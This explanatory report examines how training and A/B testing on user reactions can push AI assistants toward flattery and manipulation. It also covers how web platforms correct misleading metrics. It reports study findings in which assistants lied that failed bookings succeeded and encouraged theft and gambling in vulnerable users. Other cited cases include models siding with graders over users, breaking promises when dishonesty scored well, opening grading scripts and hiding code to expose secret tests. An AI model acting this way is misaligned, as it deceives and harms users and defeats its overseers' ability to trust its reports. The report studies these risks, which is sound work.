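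Purchases therefore help decide which ads people see. It would be more serious if they also affected the answers. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in ad revenue. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it optimizes those for helpfulness. The ad models and code are separate from the ones that produce the answers, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it trains the answering model on purchases. But these are assurances from the company that sells the ads. One could test them directly by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions with ads on and off and comparing the products it recommends, but OpenAI's descriptions of its ads include no such experiment.

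Ads run by separate code could also influence answers indirectly, by affecting which model is launched. Suppose that OpenAI compares two models in an A/B test. One answers a question about laptops in two messages and the other takes three, and each message has the same chance of showing an ad. The second model would earn 50 percent more from ads, even though the ads didn't change its answers. If revenue counted in the launch decision, it would favor the second model, just as it would have favored Bing's broken search results. OpenAI says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, but it doesn't state in its advertising principles whether ad revenue plays any part in choosing between models.

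OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. It published no figures, and the test had been running for about six weeks, far less time than Pandora's listeners took to adjust to extra ads. The low dismissal rate could also mean that people had learned to ignore the ads, as Google's users did.

The quality of ChatGPT's ads will matter if its users learn in the same way. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has brought in two outside firms to help sell its unfilled ad space, which could result in lower-quality ads.

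Advertisers can't see the queries that the system matches to their ads, and OpenAI isn't planning reports on individual prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). This protects users' privacy, but advertisers can't tell whether a sale came from someone comparing products or from someone who was upset and easily persuaded. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to judge their campaigns by sales and serious enquiries because cheap clicks can mislead. If they follow that advice, they will put more pressure on the system to find people who buy.

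### When the assistant does the buying

A user who sees an ad still decides whether to buy, but an agent that shops on someone's behalf can complete the purchase itself. This makes sales a much worse training signal for the agent. Suppose a user asks for headphones under $50, but only if there is a good pair. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for a completed purchase and 0 otherwise, buying a mediocre pair scores higher than reporting that nothing suitable is available. This reward would teach the agent to do too much, unlike Composer's, which led it to do too little because inaction was not penalized.

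Subtracting points for returned goods would help with the worst purchases. But many people keep disappointing headphones because returning them is a nuisance, and the agent would still get credit for those sales.

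## Can a trained assistant exploit reactions more than a tested web page can?

When a website tests a new button, a person designs the button and users' reactions decide whether it launches. When a developer trains an assistant on users' reactions, those reactions also shape what the assistant writes, so training should be better than A/B testing at finding whatever earns a good reaction, including flattery and deception. But websites also use powerful optimization, and users can often check the results of an assistant's work.

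### How strongly does an A/B test select?

An A/B test that decides a launch gives the developer one yes or no per proposed change, even if millions of people take part. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model after every batch of rated replies, so a single training run can use far more information about what people like than a series of these tests.

Repeated launch decisions can still add up to optimization. Suppose a company often updates its assistant and keeps only the updates that bring more people back. Most updates have side effects, since even one new line of standing instructions can change replies to unrelated questions. Some side effects make the assistant more useful, while others make it more flattering, less willing to admit ignorance, or quicker to suggest another question when the user already has an answer. The company keeps either kind if it raises retention, so it can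 end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody there wants one.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure is. Assume that each update has random effects on retention and on flattery, that the two effects have a correlation of 0.1, and that the company launches every update that raises retention. Let one unit of flattery be the standard deviation of a single update's effect. On average, each proposed update then adds

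$$0.1\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.04 \text{ units.}$$

After 100 proposals, selection has added about 4 units of flattery, while chance typically moves it by about 7 units in either direction. After 1,000 proposals, selection has added 40 units, while chance typically moves it by only about 22. Real tests measure retention imperfectly, which weakens selection further. So A/B testing alone has probably done little to shape assistants so far, but it could do more if companies automate the proposals, as SAGE does with its 48-hour cycles.

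A/B testing can also select for flattery that a model already learned in training. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in training its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which then won an A/B test.

Besides deciding which changes to launch, most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so software picks a few posts out of thousands every time someone opens the app. This is strong optimization, tailored to each user, but a feed can only choose among posts that people have already made. YouTube's video makers and Europe's political parties had to notice what the ranking favoured and change what they produced. A trained assistant writes its own replies, so training changes what it produces directly.

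### Choosing the best of n replies

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, as Chai did with four. Suppose that the true quality of an assistant's replies has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. If both follow a normal distribution, a reply with score $s$ has an expected true quality of

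$$s\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}=\frac{s}{2}.$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to describe the mildest way a proxy can mislead. Half of the winning reply's apparent advantage is luck, but choosing from more replies still improves the result.

The outcome is different if the reward model also makes a rare, systematic mistake. Suppose one reply in 100 flatters the user, flattery always gets the top score, and a flattering reply has a true quality of −1.

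| Replies to choose from | Winner's score, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | True quality, with rare flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.00 |

With four replies to choose from, a flattering one appears only 4 percent of the time, and choosing among them does more good than harm. With 100 replies, one appears 63 percent of the time and cancels nearly all the benefit of choosing. A rare mistake in the proxy seldom affects weak selection but almost always affects strong selection. A company that A/B tests a handful of candidate models is selecting weakly, as in the top rows of this table, but prolonged training can select much more strongly.

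### How far can training go before it does harm?

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern at OpenAI with early language models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized an assistant against those smaller models. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

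For choosing the best of $n$ replies, the gold score followed the curve

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the assistant from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain shrinks as $d$ grows, so the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to the reward model scoring replies unlike those it was trained on. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

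Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\beta\log d$ in place of $\beta d$. It moved the assistant much further from its starting point to get the same improvement. But when the two methods had equal scores from the smaller reward model, their gold scores were broadly similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. The danger therefore seems to come more from how hard a developer optimizes than from training itself.

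The same problem appeared in later experiments with methods that train an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

More feedback helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

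$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the square of the distance $d$, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, pushing further can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about a fifth. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large model, the best result grew in line with this formula, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model.

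In both studies, the labels come from the same large model that defines true quality. Aouad and colleagues also tried adding random errors that changed about a third of the labels, and the results followed much the same pattern. But user reactions may be wrong in a consistent direction. If people prefer a flattering reply, a perfect predictor of their ratings will score it higher too, however much data the developer collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this mismatch.

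### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training does when some of the feedback rewards harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, then the cycle repeated with new conversations.

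Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, people who wanted to drink, steal or gamble asked it for support, and it learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to take medication from work without anyone noticing.

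At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which isn't realistic for therapy-like conversations. So the researchers made most users reward good advice and only a small group reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The assistant saw notes about each user, and the notes for the small group suggested that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else good advice.

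The notes may seem to make exploitable users too easy to identify, so the team also tried less obvious clues, with half of the users exploitable. When the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to use that. When the two groups started with identical descriptions, the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

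Two kinds of safeguard gave mixed results:

- Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

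Ordinary safety tests didn't reveal the problem either. The harmful assistants scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but didn't fix the behaviour in the therapy setting, so the better scores could give a developer false confidence.

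These experiments show that training can produce such a strategy, but not how often this happens in real training. The researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble, and a tool that always fails is unrealistic. User feedback was the only reward in the basic setup, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine it with others. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful, so the results weren't limited to one model. Today's assistants are far more capable, which might make them better both at noticing that a user is vulnerable and at recognizing that they should help.

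### How an average hides harm to a few people

An ordinary A/B test would probably not reveal that an assistant mistreats 2 percent of its users. Suppose a million people get a new version, and everyone uses the assistant equally. Under the old version, each reply had a 5 percent chance of a thumbs-up. These figures are invented, and the example also assumes a perfect measure of wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100, which no company has.

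| | Other users (980,000) | Vulnerable users (20,000) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, after | 50 | 80 | 50.6 |
| Change in wellbeing | +0.5 | −20 | +0.09 |

The thumbs-up rate rises slightly, and the whole increase comes from people the new version harms. Average wellbeing rises as well, because a tiny benefit to 980,000 people outweighs a serious loss to 20,000. A guardrail on either average would not block the new version.

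LinkedIn has met a milder form of this problem on its website. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), which reviews thousands of the company's A/B tests, reports that changes with no average effect often still affected some users. In one case, LinkedIn promoted a feature without reducing average use of the rest of the site, but engagement became more unequal, and the company cancelled the change. A follow-up, *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), notes that LinkedIn runs too many tests on too many metrics to search each one for differences between groups. So many comparisons would also produce many false alarms.

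A web page can harm a small group too. Mild dark patterns, for example, worked best on less educated people. But if everyone gets the same page, a regulator or journalist can open it and see the trick. An assistant can behave well with the person inspecting it and badly with someone else, and it can adapt as it learns about a user. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that assistants' mirroring of people's beliefs increased only when the assistants could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation. Like a personalized feed, an assistant is therefore harder to inspect than a sign-up page that is the same for everyone.

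### Working for the grader

A capable model may learn to anticipate how it will be scored, which a web page can't do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined whether training makes a model act on what it thinks the software grading its work will reward. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

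The team trained two copies of each model version on invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the second learned the reverse. Both copies should write in the style they were taught users prefer if the model serves users, or the style they were taught the grader prefers if it serves the grader. Because each copy is taught both preferences, it can't just infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

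Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The way the models resolved conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

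Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

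The late version was more honest than the other when it thought honesty would score well, and much less honest when it thought honesty would score badly. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty would therefore make it look more honest than it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a simpler example. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

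The grader in the invented documents was software that scores code, so the results don't show what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would do. They do suggest a risk that a model like this, if rewarded for user reactions, would give users whatever it expected them to rate highly, even when it could tell that something else would serve them better.

### What might keep an assistant honest?

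Many of an assistant's tasks have results that someone can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a restaurant has the reservation. In the simulated booking setting, a developer could have caught the lie by comparing the assistant's message with the tool's error report. A social media platform has no comparable way to check whether an evening of videos was worthwhile. But checks can be incomplete, and some versions of o3 opened the grading script to find out what would pass. For advice about a marriage or a career, there may be no result to check for years.

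Many users also pay for their assistant and can switch to a competitor. They can ask two assistants the same question and compare the answers within minutes, so one that invents facts or writes broken code should lose users. But competition could make flattery worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three assistants side by side, more than half preferred the sycophantic one.

Real users also complain when a model's cheating gets in their way, which Cursor argues makes reward hacking easier to catch. But Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want". Complaints can't show where the reward falls short when users are happy with bad answers. A user won't complain about a bad restaurant booking until they arrive, and someone who has come to believe something false may never complain.

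It may therefore be safer to train coding or booking assistants on outcomes than to optimize a feed for clicks. The comparison with websites is more worrying for personal advice and companionship, where users' approval is often the only quick signal.

### What has happened outside simulations?

Training on real reactions has already produced reward hacking, where models exploit a flawed signal. Meta's chatbot said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and Cursor's agent avoided tasks it might fail. OpenAI's update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, although several changes contributed. The companies' accounts don't document the full pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which the benefit to users rises and then falls as optimization increases.

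Models have also gamed automated graders outside the o3 experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an outside evaluator. The model hid code in its submissions that was meant to reveal a task's secret tests. This supports the concern about graders, but it doesn't show an assistant manipulating users for their approval.

Some evidence also suggests that harm is concentrated in a small share of conversations. Sharma and colleagues used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 such conversations daily. About one in 300 conversations in the study showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the potential for harm tended to be greater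 when users were more vulnerable.

As in the simulation, the risk is greater for vulnerable people, and a developer looking at the ratings would see no sign of a problem, because these conversations are rated above average. But this doesn't show that Claude learned to target vulnerable people, who may ask more questions on which any assistant could do harm. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this is because the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings changed.

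No company's account in this record describes an assistant that learned from real reactions to treat vulnerable users differently. The published results might not reveal one, because Meta, Cursor and OpenAI mostly describe averages or individual examples. A developer could test for this behavior by sending the same request with different notes about the user, before and after training on reactions. When Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their simulated users, changing only the character traits in the notes turned sound advice into encouragement.

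## Which corrections worked for experimentation teams?

Web companies have responded to misleading reactions by changing the measures that decide their tests, by ranking content on something other than engagement, and by giving users more say. This table grades each correction by the best public evidence for it:

| Correction | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdbacks | Randomized comparisons lasting from months to two years | Strong |
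| Quick measures checked against past experiments | Hundreds of tests at Netflix and Google | Strong for outcomes a month or two away |
| Guardrail metrics | Reasoning and individual incidents | Plausible |
| Ranking by predicted survey answers | Three randomized tests at Meta | Moderate |
| Ranking by predicted dislikes | One leaked Facebook analysis | Promising |
| Quality scores | Two long experiments whose results reversed | Moderate |
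| Approval from diverse users | Correlations | Weak |
| Surveys of overall satisfaction | Answers rarely change in a test | Little use in ordinary tests |
| User controls | Few people touch them | Little effect unless on by default |

Much of the evidence about social media platforms is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues collected it from leaked Facebook documents, company blog posts and a workshop where employees described results without naming their platforms. Readers usually can't check the sample sizes or find out which similar tests failed.

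### Guardrails and holdbacks

Guardrails are hard to use well. Under Spotify's rule, a change has to pass every guardrail test. If a harmless change has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all of them only $0.9^{10}\approx 35$ percent of the time, so the team needs a much larger experiment or wider margins. A looser rule that blocks a launch only after a significant drop can let harmful changes through, and would probably have missed the fall in sessions in the invented Bing example.

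Published accounts describe how guardrails work but rarely report how much harm they prevent. A guardrail's effect also depends on which metric it protects. According to the FTC, an Amazon executive's instruction not to reduce sign-ups ruled out any page that stopped people from joining Prime by mistake.

Holdbacks have better evidence because they measure the long-run result directly. For example, they showed that Facebook's quality scores produced a benefit only after a long delay. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. In one such test, YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, and the resulting increase in daily viewers grew over more than four months.

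A company can also use a holdback to check its whole decision process. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, describe how Google chooses quick measures for a large recommendation system. The best check they have found is a group of users who get none of the changes launched based on a given measure. If the measure works, these users should end up less active than everyone else.

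But a holdback requires engineers to keep the old version working, and the people in it miss out on real improvements. Companies therefore need another way to judge most changes.

### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

A surrogate index predicts a slow outcome from several quick ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method for cases where a company, hospital or government has two sets of data. Past records show people's short-run behaviour $S$ and their long-run outcome $Y$. A new experiment shows which version people got and their short-run behaviour, but the long-run outcome isn't known yet. The analyst uses the past records to learn the average outcome for each pattern of behaviour,

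$$\mu(s)=E[Y\mid S=s],$$

and then compares the average prediction for the two groups in the experiment:

$$\text{estimated long-run effect}=E[\mu(S)\mid\text{treatment}]-E[\mu(S)\mid\text{control}].$$

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose that in past data, each extra visit in the first two weeks goes with three more visits over the year, and each extra saved item goes with one more visit. If a change adds 0.1 visits and 0.2 saved items per user, the index predicts $0.1\times 3+0.2\times 1=0.5$ extra visits over the year. The weights come from past data, so managers don't have to settle them by argument. The full version also adjusts for what the analyst knew about people before the experiment.

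Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the method needs two further assumptions. The more important one, surrogacy, is that once we know someone's short-run behaviour, knowing which version they got doesn't help us predict their long-run outcome. The other is that the relationship between short-run behaviour and the long-run outcome is the same in the past records as in the new experiment.

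Athey and colleagues use a clickbait ad to show how surrogacy can fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of people who clicked on past informative ads went on to buy, and nobody else did. A new clickbait ad raises clicks from 20 to 50 per 1,000 viewers, so an index based on clicks predicts that purchases will rise from 2 to 5. But the extra 30 people were only curious, and purchases stay at 2. Only 4 percent of clicks on the new ad lead to a purchase, so we still need to know which ad people saw to predict purchases from clicks. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error, because curious visitors tend to leave quickly.

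Teams can't detect this failure from the two data sets, because neither contains both the version people got and their long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues also prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. A team has to run at least a few long experiments to find out whether an index works.

One test of predicting long-term effects from early results used a job training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The average effect in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, but the early gains faded. An index built from records in three other places used data from those six quarters to predict a nine-year effect of 6.1 points, close to the actual 6.4. With only the first quarter's data,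 it predicted 1.1 points.

Online platforms have had mixed results. According to *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index soon gave about the same estimate of a marketing campaign's effect as actual customer revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. But at Pandora, researchers compared a range of methods that used only ordinary listening data with the true effect of extra ads, which the 21-month experiment had revealed. Sigerson and colleagues report that the methods' estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

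A likely reason is that people with plenty of free time use a product a lot both this week and next year. Their early activity predicts their later activity, but pushing other people to be more active this week won't give them more free time. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with hidden differences of this kind. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop preferred to avoid the problem by learning the weights from past experiments. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough.

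### What the Netflix tests show

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a surrogate index on the 200 Netflix A/B tests mentioned earlier, which covered 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms. The index used 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. It used only early values of the outcome itself, not clicks or other measures, and led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days of data about 95 percent of the time.

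That figure sounds better than it is, because most versions weren't worth launching on either measure. Zhang and colleagues also report that 79 percent of the versions the index would have launched were winners at 63 days, and that it found 65 percent of all the winners. Together with 95 percent agreement, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Winner at 63 days | Not a winner at 63 days |
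|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index says don't launch | 34 | 887 |

Never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decision about 90 percent of the time. The index does clearly better, but it misses about a third of the good ideas. However, it never recommended a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

Missing a third of the winners may be acceptable if Netflix can run more tests. It would need about 53 percent more to find as many winners, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that two-week tests could allow up to four times as many tests as two-month ones. Netflix would also need enough further ideas of the same quality.

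The comparison was also fairly easy. The first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was predicting. And 63 days is too short to detect an effect as slow as Pandora's.

Still, the workshop's experts agreed that an outcome's early value is often one of the best predictors of its long-term value. They named exceptions, including new products, rare events such as booking a holiday, and platforms where revenue and engagement conflict in the short term. The Bing bug is an example of the last exception, since the extra revenue during the test was a poor predictor of revenue in later years.

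### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

When the outcome a company cares about barely moves in a short test, the company needs a proxy metric. Zito and colleagues compared 70 candidate metrics across more than 300 Google experiments, with daily active users as the long-run outcome. The more often a metric changed significantly, the less closely it tended to follow long-run daily active users. The number of daily active users early in an experiment followed the long-run number most closely but was the least likely to change significantly.

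The right compromise depends on the size of the test, as Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also at Google, show with a formula. They rate a proxy by how well its measured effect in a test correlates with the true effect on the long-run outcome:

$$\text{proxy quality}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome across experiments. The signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to another, and the noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect. Multiplying the number of users by 100 divides the noise by 100. With invented values for two proxies, the best choice changes:

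| | $r$ | Noise/signal with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

The smaller test should use clicks, even though they are only loosely related to the outcome, because its result for return visits would be mostly chance. The larger test should use return visits. Across 307 real experiments, Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies, weighting them by the size of the test. In data not used to set the weights, the combination scored 0.30, a modest improvement over 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single proxy.

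Zito and colleagues also combined several metrics into a proxy, choosing weights so that improving either its sensitivity or its agreement with daily users would worsen the other. They then tracked the proxy they chose through more than 500 new experiments over six months. It changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the early number of daily users did. When the long-run number of daily users changed significantly, the proxy had detected the change 72 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the early number. The proxy and daily users never moved significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, and did so in less than 1 percent of cases in other analyses.

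This is good evidence because the experiments came after the proxy was chosen. But the proxy reacts 8.5 times as often as the long-run measure, so in most tests where it reacts, the long-run result will be too uncertain to confirm it. For those tests, Zito and colleagues can say only that the number of daily users moved in the proxy's direction on average.

Past experiments can also make a useless proxy look good. If chance puts a few more heavy users in the treatment group, clicks and return visits will both look higher, even if the change did nothing. Over hundreds of tests, such imbalances create a correlation between the measured effects on clicks and on return visits, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that raising clicks brings people back. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same correlation appears when analysts shuffle users into fake groups that all got the same version.

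*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by randomly splitting the users of each past test into two groups. A launch rule picks the winner using the first group, and the winner's effect on the long-run outcome is measured in the second. A version that won by luck in the first group gets no benefit from that luck in the second. Without the split, adding more past tests would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. On 123 past Netflix tests, a new launch rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-run measure by an estimated 33 percent, and Netflix adopted the rule. The method works for any rule, including one with guardrails, so a company could use it to find out how much long-run gain it loses by using guardrails.

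A proxy can also stop working once teams try to raise it. One participant in the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the notifications raise activity on day 7, and the old relationship no longer holds. Zito and colleagues recalculate their weights every five or six months. They also added some of the measures they had discovered to the ranking system. This led to several successful launches, but a measure that the system optimizes directly may start to rise in ways that past experiments never covered.

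Most of this work averages over all users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring how reliable a proxy is and searching for groups of users for whom the proxy fails. This would help when a change suits most people but harms a few.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Better decision metrics help a company choose between versions, but a platform can also change what its ranking optimizes for. One way is to use item-level surveys, which ask a random sample of users about a specific post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. Too few people answer to rank every item from the responses alone, so the platform trains a model to predict the answers and adds the predictions to its ranking formula.

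In 2020, Facebook used "worth your time" survey answers this way when ranking political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12 percent during a 15-day test. That drop was a change in what people saw, measured separately from the survey. But this is a single leaked result, and the test was far shorter than the two years it took for Facebook's quality scores to show a benefit.

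Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent version for short videos. Users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rule identified a video as a match, it was right 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, engagement rose by 5.2 percent and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34 percent. The better ratings mainly show that the model did what Meta trained it to do, while the results for engagement and rule violations are less circular. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

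Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. *Retentive Relevance* reports that adding these answers to a model of who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. Answers about interests or whether a post was "worth your time" made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted answers to the new question reduced reported content by 1.36 percent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 percent. Retention, measured by sessions per user, rose by only 0.03 percent, which was just significant with a margin of error of 0.026.

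The two Meta results can both be true, although they seem to disagree about whether interest ratings are related to retention. Bakhshi and colleagues studied whether a person's rating of one video helps predict that person's return. The Reels test measured whether people come back more when the whole feed suits them better, which could be true even if a single rating predicts very little.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used item-level surveys, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, calls their use for recommending content "far from pervasive". Predictions of the survey answers can be weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. With that correlation, a post whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, get an actual answer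 only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Such predictions can still improve a feed that picks a few posts out of thousands, but they will often be wrong about a particular post.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants found that people answered quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can also choose a question because it produces the answers the platform wants. Former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. Such a survey can show that users share the company's view of bad content, but it is weaker evidence if the company tried several questions and kept the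 one whose answers suited it best.

### Dislikes, quality scores and approval across divides

Clicking the small "x" to hide a Facebook post is a reaction that's harder to misread than an angry emoji. Such negative reactions are only about 0.5 percent as common as positive ones, so Facebook trained a model to predict them and used it in ranking. According to a leaked analysis, users' "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3 percent. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent. The result is encouraging because the model was trained to predict negative reactions, and using it improved several other measures.

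Some people use dislikes and reports to attack accounts they oppose. Platforms limit this by capping how much these signals count or by giving less weight to users who abuse them. Facebook found that an account was more likely to be low quality if its negative reactions came from many different kinds of people, a pattern that a coordinated group would find harder to fake.

Quality scores don't use individual reactions. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website attracts on its own. The workshop's participants generally believed that many such scores increase long-term retention. The public evidence for this is mainly the two reversals at Facebook and YouTube described earlier. Someone also has to decide what counts as quality, and a score that works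 for health advice may be useless for jokes.

Platforms can get a kind of quality score from users by looking for approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose that 40 percent of left-wing readers and 2 percent of right-wing readers like one post, while 15 percent of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average, 21 percent to 15. If the platform instead ranks posts by the lower of the two groups' rates, the second post ranks higher, 15 percent to 2.

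A 2020 Facebook study of comments found that those with a politically diverse audience were of much better quality, with less bullying and more respectful language. Twitter used a similar principle, agreement across divides, to choose which notes to attach to misleading tweets, and its researchers found that the chosen notes were more helpful and better at correcting false information. Twitter's result is more convincing because this principle decided what people saw, while Facebook's is only a correlation. Neither result shows whether people would prefer an entire feed ranked this way. Such a feed might favour pleasant posts that nobody objects to over important ones that many people dislike.

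### Why satisfaction surveys rarely move

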